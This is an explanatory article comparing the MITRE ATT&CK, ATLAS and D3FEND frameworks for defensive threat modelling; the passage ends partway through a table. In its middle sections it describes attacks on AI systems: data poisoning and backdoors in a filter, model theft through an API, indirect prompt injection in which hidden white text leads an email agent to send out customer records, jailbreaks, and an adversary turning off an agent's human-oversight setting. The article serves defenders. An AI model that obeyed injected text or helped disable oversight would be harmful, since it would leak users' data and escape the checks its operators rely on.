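# MITRE ATT&amp;CK, D3FEND and ATLAS compared for threat modelling of IT and AI systems

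## What the three frameworks are and the matrix design they share

MITRE ATT&CK, ATLAS and D3FEND are free public catalogues for people who defend computer systems. ATT&CK lists what attackers do to ordinary IT, from office computers and cloud accounts to phones and industrial control equipment. ATLAS lists what they do to systems that rely on machine learning, and D3FEND lists what defenders can do. MITRE, which maintains all three, is a US not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government. Each catalogue is a matrix, a table whose columns are goals and whose entries are ways of reaching them.

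One of their main uses is threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system, how they would do it, and what would stop or reveal the attack. A team can do this with a whiteboard and its own experience, but the result is hard to compare with anything else. If one analyst writes "credential harvesting", another writes "password theft", and a security product's alarm uses a third label, nobody can tell whether all three mean the same event. A team relying on experience can also miss attacks, because people think first of the ones they have already seen.

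A shared catalogue gives each kind of attack one name, one number and one definition. Incident reports, detection rules and test plans can then use the same number for the same attack, and a team can go down the list and check whether each entry applies to its own system. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an entry in the software consultancy Thoughtworks' guide to new technology, reports that without a shared vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. That is one firm's experience, and working through a list of several hundred attacks can become a checkbox exercise too. The team also has to work out which parts of its system are worth attacking and who might attack them, because the catalogues don't contain that information.

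### One intrusion across the ATT&CK columns

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm opens an invoice attached to an email, and a program hidden in the invoice starts to run. The program connects to a server that an intruder controls and reads the passwords saved in the web browser. The intruder uses one of those passwords to log in to the firm's file server, copies the customer records and sends them out over the same connection. An analyst might describe this case in ATT&CK's terms roughly as follows.

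| What happens | Tactic | Technique and sub-technique |
|---|---|---|
| The mail arrives | Initial Access | Phishing (T1566): Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) |
| The bookkeeper opens the invoice | Execution | User Execution (T1204): Malicious File (T1204.002) |
| The program contacts the intruder's server | Command and Control | Application Layer Protocol (T1071): Web Protocols (T1071.001) |
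| The program reads the saved passwords | Credential Access | Credentials from Password Stores (T1555): Credentials from Web Browsers (T1555.003) |
| The intruder logs in to the file server | Lateral Movement | Remote Services (T1021): SMB/Windows Admin Shares (T1021.002) |
| The intruder copies the customer records | Collection | Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039) |
| The records leave the firm | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) |

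A tactic is the goal of one stage of an attack, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the "why" of a technique. A technique is a way of reaching that goal. A sub-technique is a narrower variant, and its number is the parent's number followed by three more digits. Guides to ATT&CK use different question words for the same levels. Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a course page, calls the technique the "what", while F5's *What Is MITRE ATT&CK?* uses "what" for the tactic and "how" for the technique.

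The level below the sub-technique is the procedure, the specific way an adversary carried it out, such as the wording of the fake invoice, the file format, or the command that opened the browser's password store. Procedures have no cells in the matrix. ATT&CK records them as examples on a technique's page, next to the name of the group or malicious software involved. Security writers commonly abbreviate tactics, techniques and procedures as TTP.

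The technique is the useful level for most defensive work because adversaries find it hard to change. An intruder can rent a new server or rewrite an email in minutes, and a defence that looks for the old server's address then fails. Giving up a technique, such as stealing saved passwords, is harder. If the firm raises an alarm whenever a program other than the browser opens the browser's password store, it may catch this intruder and others who use the same technique.

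The columns run roughly in the order of an attack, but an attacker can skip or repeat them. The intruder in the example used seven of the 15 columns in the current matrix for office and cloud systems, and could have repeated some by stealing more passwords from the file server. Some techniques also appear in several columns. Valid Accounts (T1078), the use of a genuine account by someone who should not have it, appears under Initial Access and Persistence, among others, because an intruder can use the same login to get in and to stay in. A report that lists technique numbers without tactics therefore leaves out what the adversary was trying to achieve.

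The goal can even determine which technique applies. If the mail had led the bookkeeper to a false login page that asked for the password, ATT&CK would class it as Phishing for Information (T1598), in the Reconnaissance column. The two mails might look much alike to the bookkeeper, but this one would give the intruder information to use later instead of a running program.

Organisations often mark the matrix cells for techniques they can detect or block, and treat the share of marked cells as their coverage. This measure is convenient but rather coarse, because one technique can have dozens of procedures and a marked cell may mean that the organisation catches only two of them.

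### Who made the frameworks, and for whom

ATT&CK, short for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge, began at MITRE in 2013 as working material for a research project called the Fort Meade eXperiment, or FMX (Computer Weekly, 2022). The researchers wanted to know whether records from individual machines could reveal an adversary who had already entered a network. To find out, they needed a written account of what such adversaries did on Windows networks, both to test the sensors and to give the project's attackers and defenders a common language. The matrix still reflects that origin, as 12 of its 15 columns cover what an adversary does after getting in.

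MITRE made ATT&CK public in 2015, and its use has spread well beyond its original purpose. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey by an industry analyst in which more than 80% of North American organisations called it "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. The announcement doesn't identify the analyst or give the sample size, and a firm can consider a framework important without using it well. The announcement also introduced a council, with members from Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, among others, which advises MITRE but does not make the decisions.

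ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, Microsoft and a group of other companies and universities published in October 2020 for security analysts who knew ATT&CK but had little experience of attacks on models. The catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), still lists 23 October 2020 as the collection's creation date. The framework was renamed Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems in June 2021, when its website launched. According to MITRE's release notes (2021), that version had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques and 13 case studies.

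MITRE's fact sheet on ATLAS (2023) is written for both security analysts and people who develop or deploy AI. According to the fact sheet, ATLAS accepts not only observed attacks, on which ATT&CK is based, but also realistic demonstrations, including those by red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission. Each ATLAS technique carries a maturity label because an entry may describe something that no criminal has yet done.

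Industry has supplied much of ATLAS's recent growth. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with member companies. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, took part in the phase that ended in April 2026. The project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them about language models and AI agents (AI systems that take actions through tools). ATLAS now has monthly releases.

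D3FEND is the defensive counterpart. Its full name is Detection, Denial, and Disruption Framework Empowering Network Defense, according to *D3FEND Techniques* from SPARTA, a separate catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. D3FEND aims to supply a vocabulary for defensive techniques without prescribing how to implement them. MITRE (2025) dates the first beta release to June 2021 and lists the sponsors as the National Security Agency (the US signals intelligence service) and two offices of the Defense Department. The intended users include architects who decide what protection to buy or build and engineers who write detection rules.

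MITRE announced version 1.0 of D3FEND on 16 January 2025. MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* (2026) dates the same version 20 December 2024, so sources may give either year.

### Current sizes

Counts of these catalogues go out of date quickly, and a figure without a version number is of little use.

| Catalogue | Version and date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK Enterprise (office and cloud IT) | v20, 13 October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |
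| ATT&CK Mobile | v20, 13 October 2026 | 12 | 78 | 47 |
| ATT&CK ICS (industrial control systems) | v20, 13 October 2026 | 12 | 78 | 26 |
| ATLAS | 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 |
| D3FEND | 1.6.0, 31 August 2026 | 7 | no official total | no official total |

The ATT&CK figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for version 20. The notes also list the observed cases behind the Enterprise techniques: 178 adversary groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns. The matrix had 14 columns until April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. A threat model from 2025 may therefore refer to a column that no longer exists.

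The May 2026 ATLAS data file from MITRE (2026) has 101 techniques. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security analysts, gives a total of about 170 with sub-techniques. This explains why published counts differ. EC-Council, a training company, lists "170 techniques" without mentioning sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The July 2026 file keeps the 16 columns.

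The number of defensive techniques in D3FEND is harder to establish. ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework* gives a figure of over 200, and Vectra AI's *MITRE D3FEND Explained* gives 245 or more. Both companies are software vendors, and neither links its count to a specific release. Vectra AI's page covers the changes of December 2025, and MITRE has added countermeasures since then, so the current total is probably somewhat higher.

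These numbers are a poor guide to how much each catalogue covers. MITRE decides case by case whether a variant gets its own entry, and a broad entry in one matrix can correspond to several more specific ones in another.

### Why D3FEND's matrix is a different kind of table

D3FEND is laid out like the other two, with tactics across the top and techniques underneath, but its tactics are a defender's goals. In the table below, the middle column follows ServiceNow's definitions, and the right-hand column applies one D3FEND technique from each group to the bookkeeper's case.

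| D3FEND column | Defender's goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Understand the system and its behaviour | Asset Inventory: the firm knows which machines hold customer records |
| Harden | Leave less to attack | Multi-factor Authentication: the stolen password is no longer enough to log in |
| Detect | Identify malicious activity | Sender Reputation Analysis: the mail comes from a suspicious address |
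| Isolate | Contain a threat and limit the damage | Email Filtering: the mail never reaches the bookkeeper |
| Deceive | Draw the intruder into an observed environment | Decoy File: a false customer list raises an alarm when someone opens it |
| Evict | Remove the threat | Credential Revocation: the firm cancels the stolen password |
| Restore | Return the system to a better state | Reissue Credential: the bookkeeper gets a new one |

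The columns of the ATT&CK matrix, read from left to right, roughly follow the course of an intrusion. dogesec's *D3FEND for people who know ATT&CK* points out that D3FEND's columns instead describe what a defender intends and have no order in time. A firm may be detecting one intruder while it evicts another, and it should have hardened its systems before either arrived. The set of columns has also grown as MITRE has broadened its idea of what defence includes. According to the change log, MITRE added a large new section of techniques under Model in October 2022 and added Restore in October 2023.

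D3FEND has no column for Initial Access, and its Detect column is relevant to every column of ATT&CK, so nobody can find the defence against an attack by laying one matrix over the other. D3FEND instead links attacks to defences through what it calls digital artifacts, which are the files, processes, credentials and other things that both involve.

ATT&CK and ATLAS have their own lists of defences, called mitigations, which are shorter than D3FEND's. ATT&CK Enterprise has 44 mitigations. They are general measures that MITRE links directly to the attack techniques they help against, whereas D3FEND's countermeasures are defined as defensive techniques in their own right.

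### How a model works and four ways to attack it

Understanding the attacks that ATLAS adds requires some idea of how a machine-learning model is made. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm uses one to filter its email. Developers collect a large set of emails that people have already labelled as harmless or malicious. A training program feeds these to the model, compares each prediction with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error a little. After many rounds, the developers stop adjusting the weights and deploy the model, which then gives each new email a score. No one has written a rule for telling harmless emails from malicious ones, and people can't simply read from the weights which emails the filter will misclassify. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, is first trained in much the same way, except that it learns to predict the next piece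 of a text. People then direct it by writing to it.

An adversary can try to get a malicious mail past the filter by changing some words or characters until the model scores it as harmless, while keeping the mail able to fool a human reader. This does not change the model. The difficulty of the search depends on the adversary's access, which CyberDefenders calls the central variable in attacks on models. An adversary with a copy of the weights can calculate which changes will lower the score. Without a copy, the adversary can send test mails and see which get through, or train a stand-in model and hope that whatever deceives it also deceives the original. MITRE notes in the ATLAS file that this kind of offline preparation is difficult to mitigate. The firm has no log of it because it happens on someone else's computer.

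Poisoning happens earlier, during training. If the developers train the filter on emails that users have marked as harmless, an adversary with many accounts can mark malicious emails as harmless, and the next version of the filter will learn the error. A more careful adversary plants examples that teach the filter to pass any email containing a certain rare phrase, without changing how it classifies other emails. Ordinary tests will probably miss this backdoor because they do not contain the phrase. ATLAS treats poisoned data as a common means of Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. This classification fits because the backdoor would remain even if the firm changed every password.

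An adversary can steal a model in two ways, and ATLAS has a technique for each. Exfiltration via Cyber Means is an ordinary break-in in which the adversary copies the file that holds the model's weights, much as the intruder copied the customer records. Exfiltration via AI Inference API requires only permission to use the model. The adversary sends the model many inputs, collects the outputs, and trains a copy on the pairs. Each request may look like normal use, so the firm would have to detect the theft from the pattern or volume of requests. The copy is valuable in itself, and the adversary can also use it as the stand-in for finding misleading inputs.

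Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines it as crafting inputs that make the model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions and following the adversary's. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In the indirect form, which MITRE's *Indirect* covers, the malicious text reaches the model through something it reads, such as a web page or a database, and the user may never see it.

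Suppose the firm gives the bookkeeper an AI agent that reads incoming mail, searches the file server and sends replies. An adversary sends an email that has no attachment but hides a request for the customer records in white text on a white background. If the agent complies, the records leave the firm as before, but without the adversary having to plant a program or steal a password.

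## The ATLAS data file: what it takes from the IT matrix and what it adds

An analyst needs at least four ATLAS entries to record the email with the white text. The adversary uses LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) to hide the request and an indirect LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051.001) to make the agent follow it. The agent then gathers the customer records with its own tools (AI Agent Tools, AML.T0085.001) and mails them out (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0086). Unlike the ATLAS entries for Phishing and Valid Accounts, none of these four has an ATT&CK reference, the field that names an entry's counterpart in the IT matrix. The presence or absence of this reference shows, with some errors, whether MITRE borrowed an attack from ATT&CK or had to write it for AI.

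MITRE's July 2026 data file has 178 entries, made up of 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Some entries have an ATT&CK reference, and all have one or more platform labels for the kind of system they apply to. Predictive AI means models that classify or score things, such as the email filter. Generative AI means models that produce text or images, Agentic AI means systems that act through tools, and Enterprise means the ordinary IT around them. A maturity label indicates what evidence there is for the attack. For example, Valid Accounts has the ATT&CK reference T1078, the platform label Enterprise and the maturity label Realized. LLM Prompt Injection is also Realized, but it has the platform labels Generative AI and Agentic AI and no ATT&CK reference.

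### Fourteen borrowed tactics and two new ones

Of the 16 tactics, 14 also have an ATT&CK reference. The table's right-hand column paraphrases MITRE's definition of each goal. An AI artifact is something used or produced in building a model, such as its weights, training data or configuration files.

| ATLAS tactic | ATT&CK reference | What the adversary is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | TA0043 | Learn about the AI system in order to plan an attack |
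| Resource Development | TA0042 | Acquire AI artifacts, accounts, infrastructure or tools |
| Initial Access | TA0001 | Get into the AI system |
| AI Model Access | none | Gain some level of access to a model |
| Execution | TA0002 | Run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software |
| Persistence | TA0003 | Keep a foothold through AI artifacts or software |
| Privilege Escalation | TA0004 | Gain higher permissions |
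| Defense Evasion | TA0005 | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software |
| Credential Access | TA0006 | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | TA0007 | Understand the AI environment from the inside |
| Lateral Movement | TA0008 | Move through the AI environment |
| Collection | TA0009 | Gather AI artifacts and related information |
| AI Attack Staging | none | Tailor the attack to the target, using knowledge of it and access to it |
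| Command and Control | TA0011 | Communicate with compromised AI systems |
| Exfiltration | TA0010 | Steal AI artifacts or information about the system |
| Impact | TA0040 | Manipulate, disrupt, discredit or destroy AI systems and data |

The ATLAS descriptions of Privilege Escalation and Credential Access are not specific to AI. For most of the other tactics borrowed from ATT&CK, MITRE kept the name but narrowed the adversary's goal to AI systems or artifacts.

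ATLAS narrows the goal of Defense Evasion the most. Read literally, the one-sentence goal covers an adversary who gets a malicious program past a malware detector that uses machine learning, but not one who hides from a human administrator. MITRE applies the goal more loosely, so its wording is a poor test of what belongs in the column. For example, MITRE gives Defense Evasion as one purpose of LLM Jailbreak, in which an adversary gets a language model to set aside its safety rules. ATLAS also has an entry for deleting or editing messages in a user's chat history to cover the adversary's tracks.

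The definition of Execution has a similar problem. The tactic's stated goal still mentions only code, but an adversary can also make the AI behave maliciously. Some file formats for language models can hold, alongside the weights, a template that assembles the text the model receives. An adversary can edit this template to add a hidden instruction to every conversation, then publish the file for others to download. The weights are unchanged, and the template uses only functions that the software is meant to support. MITRE added this attack on 31 July 2026 as Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). On the same day it revised User Execution (AML.T0011) to include malicious behaviour by the AI as well as malicious code.

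AI Model Access has no ATT&CK reference because it covers access to a model, which an IT intruder rarely needs. Anyone who can email the bookkeeper's firm can supply input to its email filter without getting into the network. MITRE distinguishes several levels of access. An adversary may have full access to the model's internals, use its API (the interface through which programs send inputs and receive outputs), use a product that contains the model, or have access only to the place where the system collects its data. In the last case, the attack might consist of wearing a specially patterned T-shirt in front of a camera.

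Most of the ATT&CK matrix covers intruders who have entered a system without permission, not customers who send queries to a public service. If the service runs a model, however, those queries can reveal a weakness or supply the data to copy the model. Initial Access would be a misleading name for this activity, since the adversary may never enter the firm's systems. Reconnaissance would describe only part of it, because the adversary can later deliver the attack through the same channel.

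AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model, for instance by using a stand-in for the email filter. ATLAS lists three ways to get a stand-in: training a model on similar data, training one on the filter's own outputs, or downloading an existing model. In Black-Box Transfer, the adversary uses the stand-in to find inputs that also fool the original. The adversary can then check the result with a few test emails, a technique called Verify Attack (AML.T0042). MITRE notes that it may be hard to detect because it needs so few queries.

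Much of this could fit into ATT&CK's Resource Development column, which covers adversaries who rent servers or write malicious software before an attack. Poisoning, which MITRE includes in AI Attack Staging, is harder to place there because an adversary who poisons the target model has already changed the victim's system.

### ATT&CK references by platform label

The following table sorts the 178 techniques and sub-techniques by the exact set of platform labels on each.

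| Platform labels on the entry | Entries | With an ATT&CK reference |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise only | 49 | 33 |
| Enterprise and all three AI labels | 11 | 3 |
| Enterprise and Predictive AI | 1 | 0 |
| All three AI labels | 49 | 0 |
| Generative AI and Agentic AI | 32 | 0 |
| Agentic AI only | 27 | 0 |
| Predictive AI only | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 178 | 37 |

About one entry in five has a reference. If each entry counts under every label it has, 36 of 61 Enterprise entries have a reference, compared with 4 of 70 for Predictive AI, 3 of 92 for Generative AI and 3 of 119 for Agentic AI. Nearly all the references under the AI labels come from entries that also have the Enterprise label, such as Active Scanning (AML.T0006).

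The one exception is Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001). A session cookie is data that keeps a user logged in to a website, so an adversary who steals it can use the account without the password. The entry has only the Predictive AI label, yet MITRE describes its use against chat histories and the control panels of AI agents. The parent technique and the other sub-technique both have the Enterprise label, so this entry's label is almost certainly a mistake. If it were corrected, every entry with an ATT&CK reference would have the Enterprise label.

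The missing references separate attacks on IT from attacks on models less reliably than this pattern suggests. Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) has three sub-techniques, all with the Enterprise label. Pre-Print Repositories and Technical Blogs refer to T1596 in ATT&CK, while Journals and Conference Proceedings (AML.T0000.000) has no reference, for no apparent reason. User Execution has no reference either, although its sub-technique Malicious Link refers to T1204, ATT&CK's own User Execution. For Domains (AML.T0008.002), MITRE links to the ATT&CK counterpart in the description but leaves the reference field empty.

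Other gaps may be deliberate. AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) has no reference to ATT&CK, though ATT&CK has Supply Chain Compromise (T1195). The ATLAS technique covers AI-specific compromises, such as poisoned datasets and tampered models, and MITRE may have considered it too different to link. Either way, 37 is a minimum for the overlap between the two catalogues.

The references that do exist also need checking. Each gives only an ATT&CK number and a web address, so it doesn't show whether the two entries mean the same thing or one is broader. AML.T0000 and T1596 have the same name, but the ATLAS technique is about research papers and company blogs, whereas T1596 is about records such as domain registrations and digital certificates. Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) and Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) both refer to T1211. AML.T0106 should refer to T1212,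 so its current reference looks like a copying error.

A security team that has already marked the ATT&CK techniques it can detect can still save time by using the references to find ATLAS entries where the same work may help. It can't copy the marks over automatically. For example, ATLAS's Valid Accounts includes stolen API keys for AI services, and an alarm for unusual employee logins may not go off when one is used.

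The platform labels are also a risky way to shorten the list. A team modelling an AI agent might keep only the 119 entries with the Agentic AI label. It would then lose Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078), which has only the Enterprise label, even though MITRE's description includes an agent that reads a web page containing a prompt injection. Keeping the Enterprise entries as well would avoid this, but would only shorten the list from 178 entries to 169.

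### Two standards of evidence

MITRE describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS has always accepted demonstrations too, and since version 5.0.0, in September 2025, its data file has used maturity labels to show which entries are based on them. MITRE labels a technique Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a similar test on a realistic system, and Realized if an adversary has used it in a real incident.

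The July file has 68 Realized entries, 92 Demonstrated and 18 Feasible, so 110 of the 178 entries are not based on a known attack. Known attacks support a smaller share of the AI-specific entries than of the borrowed ones. Of the 61 entries with the Enterprise label, 33 are Realized, compared with 35 of the other 117. Of the 32 entries whose two labels are Generative AI and Agentic AI, only 4 are Realized.

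These figures concern attacks on AI systems and don't measure how dangerous the techniques are in general. ATLAS labels OS Credential Dumping (AML.T0090), in which an intruder extracts passwords from a computer's memory or system files, as only Demonstrated. But criminals have used it against ordinary computers for many years, and MITRE records such cases under T1003, the ATT&CK technique that the ATLAS entry references. A firm that read the ATLAS label as a general rating would badly underestimate one of the most common steps in an intrusion.

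Some labels also contradict their entries. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001), in which criminals use a cloned voice or face to deceive someone, has the label Feasible. But in the same entry, MITRE writes that adversaries have run extensive campaigns of this kind and cites a report of a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup. By MITRE's definitions, the label should be Realized.

A low rating can also reflect how hard an attack is to detect. In Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000), an adversary uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. For a hospital's model, that might reveal that someone was a patient. The attack may need only ordinary-looking queries, which the hospital would have little reason to suspect. MITRE rates the technique Feasible, which could mean that nobody has carried out the attack or that no victim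 has noticed it.

Maturity labels are therefore better for ranking techniques than for excluding them. If the bookkeeper's firm considered only Realized techniques, it would keep Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the step in which the agent mails out the records, but drop the indirect prompt injection that causes it, which MITRE rates Demonstrated. The firm's threat model would then include the theft without explaining how it began. A Realized label also does not indicate how often an attack occurs, since a single incident can justify it.

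### How the two catalogues drift apart

ATT&CK gets a major release about every six months. MITRE's *Version History* dates v17 to 22 April 2025, v18 to 28 October 2025 and v19 to 28 April 2026. ATLAS now changes monthly. An ATLAS entry's reference to ATT&CK can therefore be correct when MITRE writes it and outdated a few months later.

The most visible mismatch is in Defense Evasion, which ATT&CK version 19 split into Stealth, for adversaries who avoid notice, and Defense Impairment, for those who weaken the defences. The July ATLAS file still has Defense Evasion under its old number, TA0005, and has no column that corresponds to Defense Impairment.

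The behaviour does appear in ATLAS. Under Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), MITRE describes an adversary who turns off the setting that requires human oversight before an agent takes a harmful action. This technique is much closer to Defense Impairment than to Stealth. Masquerading (AML.T0074), which means making a malicious file look legitimate, fits better under Stealth. An analyst combining the two matrices has to sort such techniques by hand.

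Some individual technique numbers also no longer match. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a summary from a security company, describes a new ATT&CK technique called Social Engineering (T1684). Impersonation, formerly the separate technique T1656, is now one of its sub-techniques. ATLAS's Impersonation entry (AML.T0073) still points to T1656, even though MITRE last edited it on 27 May 2026, a month after the ATT&CK change. Someone who follows the link may still reach the right page, but a program that matches the two catalogues by number could miss the connection.

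Drift can also come from new ATT&CK entries. In v20, released on 13 October 2026, MITRE added both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the Enterprise matrix. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), lists prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents among them. The July ATLAS file predates these techniques, so some of its AI-specific entries may now have ATT&CK counterparts that it does not reference, and the clear separation between the platform labels may not last.

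The ATLAS matrix has also changed. The file dates Command and Control to April 2024 and Lateral Movement to October 2025, so an older description of ATLAS may correctly omit them. Adding Lateral Movement raised the number of tactics from 15 to 16.

A threat model should therefore record the versions of both catalogues. The ATLAS reference field doesn't include an ATT&CK version, so an analyst can't tell from an entry which release MITRE meant. For ATLAS, the version number, 2026.07, is a safer guide than the dates at the top of the file, which give 27 May 2026 as the last modification although MITRE changed many entries on 31 July. MITRE keeps old versions of the ATT&CK website online, so an analyst can look up what an ATT&CK number meant when someone used it.

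### Separate matrices or a single one

Much of this drift would disappear if MITRE put all the attacks in one matrix. MITRE would no longer have to maintain two entries for Phishing or Valid Accounts, and a security team could use one set of technique IDs to record an attack that crosses from a model into ordinary IT. This is particularly useful for AI agents, because an adversary might hide an instruction in an email, have the agent find a password, and then use it to log in to the file server. A single matrix would also help the many teams that have already organised their alerts and reports around ATT&CK and may never adopt another catalogue.

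Cunningham and Dotter say MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models, though still essential, don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The data file supports this. Nearly two-thirds of its entries have no Enterprise label, and of those only the cookie entry, which is probably mislabelled, has an ATT&CK reference. This supports adding new entries, but it doesn't show that they need a separate matrix. MITRE could add AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging to ATT&CK as two more columns, and it was willing to divide an existing column in April.

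Another argument for a single matrix is that ATT&CK classifies behaviour, not tools. Positive Technologies describes MITRE's approach this way, and says that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same. This seems right for adversaries who use AI as a tool, since a phishing email is still phishing if a language model wrote it. ATLAS nevertheless includes several such attacks, including Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000) and Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102). They could move to ATT&CK without much loss.

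The argument is weaker when the model is the target. An adversary who plants a backdoor in the email filter's training data is not speeding up an old attack, and the usual clean-up after a break-in would not remove the backdoor. A broad ATT&CK technique for tampering with data might technically include this attack, but the filter's developers would not learn from it what to look for.

ATT&CK is adding some of these attacks anyway. The v19 text that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces mentions adversaries who use invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails or documents. With the additions in v20, the same event can have an ID in each catalogue, and two analysts may choose different ones, which is the confusion a shared vocabulary is supposed to prevent. This would be less of a problem if MITRE used ATLAS for early evidence and ATT&CK for attacks that adversaries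 have adopted, and kept references between the two up to date.

The difference in evidence is harder to resolve. If MITRE merged the catalogues under ATT&CK's standard, it might have to leave out most of the 110 entries that are not yet Realized. Developers need to know about some of these before an attack happens, because retraining a model or redesigning an agent takes time. If MITRE admitted them all, the matrix would no longer be a record of what adversaries have done. MITRE could label entries by maturity and let users filter them, but coverage figures would become even harder to interpret, because a product might reach a high percentage by detecting laboratory attacks while missing common ones.

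Another reason for a separate catalogue is that it can be updated faster. ATLAS grew from 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 to 178 in July 2026, and many of the additions concern AI agents. On ATT&CK's schedule, a technique that narrowly missed one major release could not be added until the next, about six months later.

MITRE could reduce the drift without a full merger. ATT&CK already has separate matrices for office and cloud IT, mobile devices and industrial control systems, all under one version number. ATLAS could become a fourth matrix, with its own columns and maturity labels, and MITRE could update the references whenever it renumbered a technique. The main difficulty is that ATLAS would have to change less often, or MITRE would have to let it change more often than the other matrices.

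## D3FEND: how it links attacks to countermeasures, and what it returns for attacks on AI

Once the bookkeeper's firm has identified the techniques in an attack, it needs to know what would stop or reveal them. MITRE links defences directly to each technique in ATT&CK and ATLAS, but in D3FEND it describes attacks and defences separately, by what each does to the accounts, files and other parts of a computer system. Software then uses these descriptions to work out which defences are relevant to which attacks. This produces useful lists for many attacks on ordinary IT, but it produced no defences for 25 ATLAS techniques whose D3FEND pages date from August to October 2026.

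### An ontology built from patents

D3FEND is an ontology, a machine-readable set of classes and relations. For example, User Account is a class, Local User Account is a narrower class inside it, and "uses" is a relation that can connect an attack to either. MITRE writes the ontology in the Web Ontology Language, a standard format, so a program can combine its statements to derive connections that nobody entered by hand. The ontology and the facts recorded using it, such as which patent describes a defence, make up what MITRE calls a knowledge graph.

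D3FEND grew out of a lack of clear information about security products. *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Kaloroumakis and Smith, 2021) explains that vendors' white papers and marketing didn't describe how the products worked in enough detail for an engineer. Analyst firms also published new product categories every year, although the underlying technology had changed only modestly. Patents were more informative because inventors have a strong motive to explain how their technology works and how it differs from others. The team reviewed more than 500 patents and sorted the defences by function.

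One of the resulting entries is Process Code Segment Verification. When a program starts, the computer loads its machine code from disk into memory, where an intruder may change it without touching the file. Over two decades, several vendors had developed very different products to check that the code in memory was as expected. D3FEND gives this function a single name, so a buyer can ask each vendor when its product makes the check, what it compares the code with, and what happens if they differ.

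At first the researchers tried to answer a long list of questions about each patent, but this took too long, and many patents didn't contain the answers. They then noticed that the type of data a technology took in was key to understanding how it worked. They defined these types more precisely, and these definitions became D3FEND's ontology of digital artifacts.

### How the inference works

MITRE's *Digital Artifact* defines the term broadly, as an information-bearing object that is in a digital computer system or encoded for use with one. According to Kaloroumakis and Smith, such an object becomes an artifact when an attacker or defender interacts with it. It doesn't have to be observable, so a file on the intruder's own computer counts even though the bookkeeper's firm will probably never see it.

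D3FEND links an attack to a countermeasure in three steps:

1. MITRE records what the attack does to an artifact. For example, Valid Accounts (T1078) uses a User Account.
2. MITRE separately records what a countermeasure does to an artifact. Account Locking disables a User Account.
3. Both statements concern User Account, so the software links Account Locking to Valid Accounts.

D3FEND can also link an attack to a countermeasure when their artifacts are related but not identical, because it arranges artifacts in a hierarchy. For example, the configuration file of a Linux background service is a kind of configuration file, which is a kind of file. Similarly, the countermeasure Multi-factor Authentication uses a Credential, and the attack Steal Application Access Token (T1528) accesses an Access Token, which is a kind of credential, so D3FEND links the two.

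The main advantage is that MITRE doesn't have to judge every pair of attack and defence. Four attacks (Valid Accounts, Account Manipulation, Create Account and Account Access Removal) and seven countermeasures act on User Account, so eleven statements produce 28 links. If MITRE adds an eighth countermeasure, one new statement links it to all four attacks.

*ISADM* (2025) builds this step into a threat-modelling method that combines ATT&CK and D3FEND with STRIDE, an older classification of threats. In the method's ninth step, an analyst takes an attack such as spearphishing, finds the artifacts it produces, such as email messages, and collects every countermeasure that acts on them as a candidate for the defence.

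### Valid Accounts, worked through

D3FEND's page for Valid Accounts (T1078) shows the technique's links as a graph. The central artifact is User Account, and MITRE's April 2026 data list nine countermeasures for it. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the intruder who logged in to the file server with the bookkeeper's password.

| Countermeasure | D3FEND column | Relation to the artifact | In the bookkeeper's case |
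|---|---|---|---|
| Access Modeling | Model | maps User Account | The firm records who can open the customer records |
| Agent Authentication | Harden | strengthens User Account | The server demands better proof of who is logging in |
| Change Default Password | Harden | strengthens User Account | No help, since the intruder stole a password the bookkeeper had chosen |
| Domain Account Monitoring | Detect | monitors Domain User Account | An unusual login raises an alarm, if the firm manages the account centrally |
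| Local Account Monitoring | Detect | analyzes Local User Account | The same, if the account exists only on one machine |
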